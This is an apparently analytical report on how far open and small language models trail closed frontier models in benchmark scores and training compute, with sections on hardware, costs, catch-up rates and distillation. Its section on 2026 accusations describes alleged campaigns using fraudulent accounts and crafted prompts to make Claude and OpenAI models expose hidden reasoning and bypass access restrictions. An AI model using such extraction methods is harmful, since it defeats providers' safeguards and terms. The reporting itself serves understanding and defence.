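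13.6 (weights) + 6.6 (cache) + 2.0 (overhead) ≈ 22.2 GiB,

which just fits in the card's 22.4 GiB. They set the limit at 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for its successor, the RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500.

The lag is the average gap in months between two trend lines, one fitted to the best scores of small open models over time and the other to the best scores of any model. It was 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, 6.3 on the Intelligence Index and 12.4 on LM Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers.

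The table shows how much the lag varies around those averages for individual models in Epoch's data. For each model, it gives the time since a closed model first scored at least as high.

| Small open model | Release | Test | Score | First closed model to reach it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (Qwen 32B) | January 2025 | GPQA Diamond | 62% | o1-mini, September 2024 (62%) | 4.3 months |
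| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | LM Arena | 1,363 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version (1,367) | 4.6 months |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | GPQA Diamond | 43% | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 (47%) | 12.4 months |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | July 2025 | GPQA Diamond | 74% | o1, December 2024 (75%) | 7.3 months |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B (July version) | July 2025 | Intelligence Index | 53 | o3-mini, January 2025 (55) | 5.9 months |

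Google's Gemma 3 was less than five months behind in users' votes but more than a year behind on science questions. A small model can store less knowledge, so its developer may have to choose what it will be good at. Epoch warns that small open models are more likely to be optimised for particular benchmarks and that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

The assumption of 8,000 tokens also favors small models. Epoch notes that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens of output, which would increase the cache from about 6.6 GiB to 15 GiB. On Epoch's formula, the largest model that fits on an RTX 5090 would then have about 25 billion parameters instead of 40 billion, and neither EXAONE 4.0 nor Qwen3 30B-A3B would fit. There are ways to shrink the cache. People can also run larger models by moving some of the weights to the computer's main memory, but the models then run much more slowly.

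### Newer evidence

Epoch AI's list of its work on open models included no update to this estimate as of late November 2026. The newer evidence comes from other sources and is weaker.

*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open model that runs on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory, the most Apple offered throughout the period. The top score for such models on the Intelligence Index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. The article describes this as a doubling every 10.7 months and compares that rate with Moore's Law, but the comparison means little because a score of 20 on this index does not represent twice the intelligence of a score of 10.

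Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, from April 2026, scored 46 and takes up 15 GB at four bits per weight, which is within Epoch's size limit for a single RTX 4090 gaming card. It was only six points behind DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the strongest open models of any size, which came out two days later. The article gives no scores for closed models, so it does not show how many months Qwen3.6 27B was behind the frontier.

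In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) forecast that a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, so that means about the end of 2027, or 21 months after the release of GPT-5.4, the closed model that GLM-5.2 matched. Osman runs a local AI company and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the wait. This is only one person's forecast, but together with imec's results it gives reason to doubt that Epoch's upper limit of 12 months still holds for demanding work such as coding.

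### How small models catch up

Many recent models activate only some of their parameters for each token. This design, called a mixture of experts, divides the parameters into blocks called experts, and the model selects a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts and activates about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters.

A mixture-of-experts design speeds up a model but does not reduce the memory it needs, because any expert may be needed for the next token. A conventional model with 70 billion parameters has to read about 40 GB of 4-bit weights for every token. A MacBook Pro with Apple's M4 Max chip can read 546 GB a second, which limits it to about 14 tokens a second, and in practice it produces eight to 12. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is larger but activates only 5.1 billion parameters per token, and it runs at 40 to 60 tokens a second on the same laptop. The design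 therefore helps most on machines with plenty of slow memory. It can be a disadvantage on a gaming card, where memory capacity is the limit, because a mixture-of-experts model usually performs worse than a conventional one with the same total number of parameters, according to Epoch.

Lowering a model's precision from 16 bits per weight to four cuts the memory needed to store it to about a quarter, but makes the model somewhat less accurate. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* puts the loss at one to three points on the Intelligence Index for conventional models, though it does not describe a test behind this figure. Closed models gained about nine points in the three months between GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5, so a loss of three points would add about a month to the lag. Most published scores, including many of those Epoch used, come from full-precision hosted versions, so they don't reflect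 this loss.

The loss is larger when the compression is more extreme. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has the laptop score of 47, fits in 128 GB only because a volunteer cut most of its weights to about two bits. That score is for the uncompressed version, so on a laptop the model may be no better than Qwen3.6 27B. Models that their developers release in 4-bit form, such as gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K3, don't have this problem because the hosted and downloaded versions use the same weights.

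Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B on outputs from R1. The Qwen model's score on GPQA Diamond rose from 47% to 62%, while its size stayed the same.

### Running costs

Hosted open models are often much cheaper than the closed models they match, but the saving varies. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run of its simulated cyberattacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

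V4 Pro made less progress in the attack than either Opus model, so a fairer comparison uses tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. On those tasks, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, about 2.5 times as much. AISI used other companies to host the open models, so its bills may have differed from these figures.

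CAISI found a much smaller saving than AISI did because it compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap closed model of similar overall ability. V4 Pro cost between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini, depending on the benchmark. Much of the saving in AISI's figures therefore comes from comparing an open model with an expensive flagship.

These prices also change quickly. In May 2026, CAISI listed V4 Pro at $0.0145 per million tokens for cached input, which is text the model has already processed. Even if all 100 million tokens in an AISI run had been charged at that rate, the lowest on the list, the run would have cost $1.45. AISI reported a cost of $1.19, which implies that DeepSeek had cut its prices by July.

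Over longer periods, *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of five to ten a year. Mozilla reports a slower fall, by a factor of up to 50 in three years, or about 3.7 a year. Both figures are based on what customers pay for hosted models, which falls partly because providers compete.

Anyone who runs a model privately pays as much for an idle machine as for a busy one. A month of Hyperstack's $64-an-hour set-up costs as much as about 1,000 of AISI's runs with GLM-5.2. imec found that owning a machine cost about as much as renting one if only its working hours counted, but that the comparison changed a lot with how heavily people used it.

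### From a closed release to a gaming card

The best open models took between five and six months to catch up with o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024, and a small one took just under eight. The updated DeepSeek R1 was almost level with o1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in May 2025. In late July, Qwen3 30B-A3B, which fits on one gaming graphics card, scored 53 on the Intelligence Index, one point more than o1.

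GPT-5.4 was only partway through the same sequence by September 2026. The dates for a gaming card in the last two rows are projections.

| Stage | Date | Time after GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 released | Early March 2026 | – |
| Hosted open model (GLM-5.2) | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Open model on one server | By about 1 September 2026 | Up to 6 months |
| One gaming card, at Epoch's 2025 pace | September 2026 to March 2027 | 6–12 months |
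| One gaming card, by Osman's forecast | About the end of 2027 | About 21 months |

On 1 September, the best model that could run on a single GPU of any kind was still about 11 points below GPT-5.4's level, so the early end of Epoch's range was already unlikely.

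## How far behind are open models in training compute?

Kimi K2.5, the leading open-weight model of January 2026, was less than six months behind the closed frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). But it was almost three years behind in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a third of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4, which was released in March 2023.

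Compute figures are much less precise than benchmark scores. Developers of closed models rarely say how much compute they used, so outsiders have to estimate it, sometimes from very little information.

### How analysts estimate training compute

Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication. For a language model, a good approximation is

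C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model reads in training. When the model processes a token, it does one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

In a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters take part in the calculation for a given token, so N counts only those. The notes in Epoch AI's *Open vs closed model performance* apply the formula to DeepSeek-V2, which activates 21 billion parameters and read 8.1 trillion tokens:

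6 × 21 billion × 8.1 trillion ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Counting all the parameters would make the estimate far too high. DBRX, an open model that Databricks released in March 2024, activates 36 billion of its 132 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 12 trillion tokens. The formula gives 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the active parameters and 9.5 × 10²⁴ with all of them.

Most developers of open models publish both the parameter count and the number of training tokens, but some don't. Tramel's *Synthetic pretraining tracker* lists the training tokens of xAI's Grok-1 as undisclosed, although anyone can download the model. The weights show how many parameters a model has but not how much text it was trained on.

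For closed models, both numbers are usually secret. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) describes the shortage of such data on large proprietary models as a challenge, even after its researchers collected token counts by hand from developers' pages and papers. Analysts can instead start from the hardware:

C ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × training time.

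Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, would perform 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. At 30% utilisation the total would be 2.3 × 10²⁵, and an outsider may be unsure of the other three numbers too. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* uses this method for GPT-4 and labels the result, 2.1 × 10²⁵, as low-precision.

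A third method estimates training compute from a model's benchmark scores. Epoch AI combined it with information about the hardware to estimate that Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra took 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The method is a weak basis for comparing open and closed models because it assumes that models with similar scores needed similar amounts of compute. If closed developers used much more compute to reach the same scores, the estimates would not show the difference.

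A statement by the company Inflection provides a partial check on Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute. Inflection said that its model Inflection-2.5 used 40% as much compute as GPT-4. By Epoch's estimate, that would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than the 1.0 × 10²⁵ Inflection had reported for the weaker Inflection-2. Epoch therefore assumed that the newer model used at least as much compute as the older one. If so, and if the 40% figure is right, GPT-4 used at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a fifth more than Epoch's estimate. But Inflection may have based its figure on an outsider's guess about GPT-4.

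Even Epoch AI's "high-precision" estimates need some caution. One of them is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Z.ai's GLM-4, based on parameters and data. In its notes on a later version of GLM-4, which has the same estimate, Epoch cites Z.ai's figure of ten trillion tokens but says it found no information about the number of parameters. The estimate implies about 200 billion parameters, a figure Epoch presumably assumed.

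### From Falcon to Llama 4

*The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), the technical paper for an early family of open models, put open models about 18 months behind closed ones in pretraining compute and found that the gap was not widening. Pretraining is the main phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Few open models at the time had been trained with more than about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, while Kimi K2.5 later used over six times that much.

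Epoch AI looked at compute as well as benchmarks in its November 2024 report because, as TIME explained, compute had historically been a good proxy for capability. The report's range of 5 to 22 months, which Longterm Wiki reproduces from an Epoch text, is the lag in benchmark performance, not in compute.

Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, making it one of the first open models to match GPT-4's compute. Mistral Large 2 followed a day later with an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Open developers therefore took 16 months to match GPT-4 in compute, the same time they took to match it on benchmarks.

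As with benchmarks, the lag is shorter when measured against a closer reference model. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023, was probably the first closed model to use more compute than Llama 3.1 405B. Measured from that announcement, Llama 3.1 405B was between seven and eight months behind. This depends on Epoch's low-precision estimate of Gemini's compute. If that estimate is more than about a third too high, Llama 3.1 405B used more compute than Gemini.

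Meta trained Llama 4 with much less compute than Llama 3.1 405B, although TIME had suggested that the release could shrink the gap further. Epoch AI estimates that Llama 4 Scout took 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a ninth of the figure for Llama 3.1 405B, and that the more capable Llama 4 Maverick took 2.2 × 10²⁴, about a seventeenth.

Meta had not cut back on data. Both Llama 4 models activate 17 billion parameters per token, while Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion. Rearranging the formula gives the amount of text behind each estimate:

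- Llama 3.1 405B: 3.8 × 10²⁵ / (6 × 405 billion) ≈ 16 trillion tokens
- Llama 4 Maverick: 2.2 × 10²⁴ / (6 × 17 billion) ≈ 22 trillion tokens

Maverick was trained on more text but needed far fewer operations per token, and it still scored more than five ECI points higher. Other developers made similar choices. Epoch AI finds that the ratio of training data to active parameters in open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* points out that training a small model on a lot of text also makes it cheaper to run.

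### Years behind in compute, months behind in capability

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for some of the main models since GPT-4. Epoch marks the figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative.

| Model | Release | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Open | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 |
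| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Open | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 0.16 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | Closed | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | Open | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.10 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 24 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.20 |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | Open | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 0.21 |
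| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 0.28 |

Kimi K2.5 came out more than 34 months after GPT-4 but used less training compute. Moderate errors in the estimates would not change this, because Epoch's figure for GPT-4 would have to be 3.6 times too high for the two models to have used the same amount. The Inflection check suggests that Epoch's figure may be too low.

The training compute of leading open models fell by a factor of 11 in the five months between Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, then rose by a factor of only 1.7 over the next 13 months, to Kimi K2.5. Llama 3.1 405B therefore used more than six times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, and the length of the lag depends on which open model is compared with closed ones. In January 2026, the lag was about two years for the open model with the most compute, measured from Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and almost three years for the most capable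 open model.

Either figure is much longer than the capability lag. In July 2025, Alibaba released the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B, which Epoch AI estimates was trained with 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Grok 4, released 16 days earlier, may have used about 100 times as much compute but scored less than two ECI points higher. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 later scored slightly above Grok 4. Even if the speculative compute estimate for Grok 4 is ten times too high, Grok 4 used almost nine times as much compute as Kimi K2.5.

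Grok 4 is an extreme case, since GPT-5 outscored it with perhaps an eighth of the compute. GPT-5 is the more informative comparison because it was the leading closed model of its time. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 11 times as much compute for GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, and GPT-5 scored 1.8 points higher.

Training compute predicts capability poorly across models of different ages. Anthropic's Claude 2, from July 2023, used an estimated 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scored 120 in the October 2025 edition of the ECI. The updated DeepSeek R1, from May 2025, used 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scored 140. That 20-point gap is as large as the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

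Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models closely, argued in February 2026 that the performance gap was holding steady at about six months. It noted that many people would have expected the gap to grow more noticeably, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have far more resources for training and research.

### Kimi K3 and other models of 2026

Compute estimates are sparser for newer models. Epoch AI's May 2026 table has none for the open models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.6, or for closed models such as GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Calculating the compute lag for spring 2026 would therefore require estimates from other sources for both open and closed models.

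For Kimi K3, released in July 2026, the formula gives a rough idea. The model activates about 104 billion parameters per token. If Moonshot trained it on between 22 and 40 trillion tokens, the amounts that Epoch's estimates imply for the two Llama 4 models, the total would be

6 × 104 billion × 22 to 40 trillion ≈ 1.4 to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That range includes GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the assumption about the data is roughly right, the best open model returned to GPT-4's level of training compute about 40 months after GPT-4's release. Kimi K3 would have used two to four times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, but still less than Llama 3.1 405B.

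Chinese developers may also be able to use more compute than their open releases suggest. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Qwen3-Max, which Alibaba kept closed, is 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about three times its estimate for the open Qwen3-235B.

New closed frontier models also do not always use more training compute than their predecessors. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* says that OpenAI concentrated on post-training, the training that follows pretraining, for GPT-5. Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs once it had worked out how to scale post-training productively. The compute lag would then grow even if open models kept pace on benchmarks.

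### What the estimates leave out

The formula covers pretraining, but modern models also go through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Epoch's estimates seem to allow for some of this. Its figure for the updated R1 is 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with 3.4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek started from. Outsiders know much less about how long this phase lasts for closed models. If closed developers use more compute for it, comparing pretraining alone understates the compute gap.

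Estimates of training compute also normally count only the final training run. Before that run, developers train many smaller models to test ideas, and some large runs fail or produce models that nobody outside the company sees. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, although GPT-5's final run used less.

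Companies with less compute also use much of it for experiments. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. The cost of a model's final run is therefore a poor guide to what a newcomer would have to spend to develop a similar model.

The estimates also omit the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training text written by other models. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, a third of the compute needed to train on it. A model with 100 billion active parameters would need about 2 × 10²³ FLOP to generate a trillion tokens, or about 3% of the estimate for Kimi K2.5. If the developer generated ten drafts for every one it kept, the total would rise to about a third of the estimate.

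Running a model also takes compute. Reasoning models use a lot of it, which is why *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* leaves them out of its analysis. Two models with the same training compute can differ widely in how much compute they use to answer each question.

The hardest omission to account for is the compute used to train a model whose outputs other models are trained on. When DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B on answers from R1, the smaller model benefited from the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that DeepSeek had already used on R1. Adding all of that compute to every model trained on R1's answers would count it many times, but leaving it out understates the compute a developer would need to reach the same result without a stronger model to copy.

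## How do developers with less compute follow so closely?

In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Anson Ho cites this comparison in *Keeping up with the GPTs*, his April 2026 essay for Epoch AI, and asks whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up by using their own more efficiently. They can invent better methods, copy other companies' methods, or train on the outputs of stronger models. But a method narrows the gap only if it helps them more than it helps the leaders, because doubling everyone's efficiency would still leave a tenfold gap.

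### Reaching a known capability gets cheaper

The compute needed to reach an already demonstrated capability falls each year, and the factor by which it falls is called catch-up efficiency. Estimates vary widely. Ho and other researchers put it at about 3 in a 2024 paper on language models. Epoch AI's December 2025 paper gave about 6, with a range of 1 to 50. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, estimated 16 to 60.

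Suppose a follower's training runs are k times smaller than the leader's and catch-up efficiency is g. The follower then reaches the leader's present level after

t = ln k / ln g years.

For a tenfold shortage of compute, the lag works out to 25 months if g is 3, 15 months if it is 6, 10 months if it is 16 and just under 7 months if it is 60. All are longer than the four to six months Epoch AI measured in early 2026.

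The formula assumes that the follower's compute stays the same while it catches up, and that the leader got as much out of its compute as anyone could have at the time. The second assumption is often false. Grok 4, for example, probably used far more compute than other models of similar ability.

Individual pairs of models can suggest much faster rates. DeepSeek-V2 roughly matched GPT-4 after 14 months with about a twentieth of the compute, a factor of 13 a year. Ho cites a speculative guess that o1 took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the estimate for DeepSeek R1. If that guess is right, the updated R1 almost matched o1 within six months on a tenth of the compute, a factor of well over 100 a year. But neither pair is a good guide to the typical rate, because these pairs stand out for how well the follower did, and reasoning training was an unusually large improvement.

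Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier because the follower knows that the goal is reachable. The leader has to discover which methods work at a scale nobody has tried, and it spends compute on experiments that fail. The follower can read published work and train on a stronger model's answers. The first model to reach a given level also usually uses more compute than necessary.

Catch-up efficiency combines the effects of better algorithms, copied methods and distillation. It measures how quickly followers catch up but doesn't explain how they do it.

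### Published methods, staff and knowing what is possible

Developers with little compute come up with important ideas. Language models need a lot of memory to process long texts, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* traces a series of designs that reduced this need. The first, from 2019, made long texts practical but lowered the quality of the model's answers. Later designs recovered most of the lost quality, and the latest, multi-head latent attention, came from DeepSeek.

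A shortage of compute may even encourage such work, because a risky experiment takes less compute when the training run is small. But Ho doubts that the followers innovate faster overall. OpenAI and Google developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Testing whether an idea works at scale takes compute, and some ideas save more compute in larger training runs.

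The leaders can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Ho finds that the American salaries are about twice as high even after adjusting for the cost of living.

Copying methods is a more plausible advantage for followers. Researchers talk to each other, change employers and work out unpublished methods from what a company has revealed. Sometimes knowing that something can be done is enough. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months, knowing only the outline of its design. Their system scored about 80% on an accuracy measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%, and it may have used half the compute.

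Reasoning models spread in a similar way. Several developers released their own within months of o1, some with several times less training compute. Ho has heard informally that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If so, knowing that the method worked and having staff who could figure out the rest mattered more than any published instructions.

Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of release would still have to train a model, which Ho supposes might take three months. That would account for much of a four-month lag. Training can take less time if the developer already has a suitable model to improve, as DeepSeek did when it built R1 from DeepSeek-V3.

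Ideas also flow in both directions. The leaders read DeepSeek's papers, and researchers move from universities to OpenAI as well as from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral. Economists have estimated that a company's market value rises by 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. Market value is a poor measure of efficiency, but Ho reasonably doubts that an effect of this size could offset a tenfold shortage of compute.

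### How distillation works

Originally, distillation meant training a small "student" model to reproduce all the probabilities a larger "teacher" model assigns to possible next tokens. Outsiders usually see only the teacher's text, not these probabilities. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, describes distillation as authorised when a company uses its own models or an open model with a permissive licence. In those cases, the student can also learn from the teacher's internal activations.

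A company that copies a competitor's closed model would typically go through these steps:

1. It chooses a skill, such as coding, and writes or generates thousands of prompts that call for it.
2. It sends the prompts to the stronger model and saves the answers, along with the reasoning behind them if it can get it.
3. It removes duplicates and mistakes, sometimes with the stronger model's help.
4. It trains its own model to predict the saved answers token by token. This is called supervised fine-tuning.
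5. It may then use reinforcement learning, with the stronger model grading its own model's attempts at new problems.

A model's reasoning is valuable for distillation because it shows the student model how to reach an answer, so many American developers hide it. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek got around this by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

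Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, can work with little data. DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's outputs with about 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or about four billion tokens, while pretraining takes trillions. The stronger model's owner also supplies the compute that generates the answers, which leaves the follower's chips free for other work.

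### The accusations of 2026

In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities. It said it identified the companies from internet addresses, payment patterns and other data attached to the requests. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

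That same month, OpenAI also complained to a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Google reported a campaign of over 100,000 prompts but did not name the company behind it.

In September, Anthropic's next report described much larger campaigns by seven Chinese companies. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives figures for each. The table lists four of them with those from February.

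| Company | Period or report | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February report | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | February report | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February report | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | May–July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May–July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | June–July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |

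Alibaba's accounts allegedly tried to make Claude reveal its reasoning by adding the same instruction to every request. Anthropic said Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' questions to Claude. The Moonshot customers then saw Claude's answers but thought they were using Kimi.

Two days before that report, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies in a joint alert, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the agencies traced DeepSeek's activity back to at least late 2024.

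On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling its models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI said the campaign began on 1 July and used carefully worded prompts to expose hidden reasoning. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* raises the possibility that this helped Moonshot train Kimi K3. A large contribution is unlikely, because Moonshot released K3 on 16 July and the surge that OpenAI described came on 24 and 25 July.

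The latest allegation came in October, when The Information cited unnamed people who said Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs to train Kimi K3.1 Pro and an update to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody has published server logs or training data to support this claim.

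The accused companies have said little publicly. None of the three companies named in February had responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Moonshot has since denied developing its models through distillation. The Chinese government also rejects the accusations and has threatened countermeasures if the United States uses the accusations to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

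Independent researchers have also objected. After Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) cited researchers who pointed to a lack of evidence and to K3's own technical innovations. The timing also casts some doubt on Kratsios's claim. By SemiAnalysis's dates, Fable 5 came out about five weeks before K3, so its answers could have helped only with the last stages of training.

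Reports of large-scale collection are hard to dismiss because several American companies and agencies describe the same practices. But the companies' figures come from private logs, and Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the developers they accuse. The logs also can't show what a follower did with the answers or how much its model improved.

### How much does distillation help?

In May 2026, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage said he had seen no good quantitative analysis of the effect of training on copied answers. A month later, *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, explained why such an analysis is difficult. Researchers would have to train the same model twice, once with the copied data and once without. They lack the copied answers and the Chinese developers' models and training data, and training at full scale would cost hundreds of millions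 of dollars.

CNAS still concludes that distillation matters a great deal, partly because skilled companies in a competitive market would not spend so much effort on something useless. It also cites a researcher at Fudan University who urged Chinese AI companies to stop relying on shortcuts. This is decent evidence that distillation helps, but it doesn't show whether copied data saves a follower a few weeks or a year.

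The best public measurements come from models whose developers disclosed their methods. Ho compares R1 with smaller Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
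| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model nearly matched R1 on MATH but scored 22 points lower on GPQA Diamond, which requires more scientific knowledge. Ho estimates that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed several-fold on GPQA and more than a hundredfold on MATH. A company that focused only on mathematics tests could therefore make distillation look far more powerful than it is across all skills.

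For broader abilities, Ho uses two indirect comparisons. The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its method. OpenAI's mini models may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time. Using fewer tokens or parameters does not necessarily reduce compute by the same factor. Ho tentatively concludes that distillation makes a follower's compute several times as effective, but probably not ten times.

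If the true factor were four, a tenfold compute shortage would shrink to 2.5-fold. At the 2024 paper's catch-up rate of threefold a year, closing that remaining gap would take ten months, compared with 25 months for the full tenfold gap. Using one of the higher rates would risk counting distillation twice, because those rates cover years when developers were already using it.

The amount of data collected also varied a lot between companies. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute, estimated that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. At that average length per exchange, MiniMax collected more than 100 billion tokens and DeepSeek fewer than four billion. CNAS divides the total equally among the three companies and says that each share would exceed R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude". An equal share would be only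 about eight to 20 times as large as the 6.4 billion tokens that CNAS gives for R1.

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026, after the first report but before the 12 million exchanges in July. On Anthropic's published figures, Claude's answers were therefore only a small part of what went into V4 Pro. DeepSeek may have run other campaigns that Anthropic did not detect, or collected more from OpenAI. But distillation from Claude does not convincingly explain every strong Chinese model.

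### A small budget and a narrow target

A developer can also save compute by training one main model instead of maintaining several, and by publishing the weights so that other companies can host the model. In Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues that Moonshot can gain influence through an open model even if it lacks the hardware to serve every user itself.

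There is a limit to how far this goes, because MiniMax and Z.ai still spend more on experiments than on final training runs.

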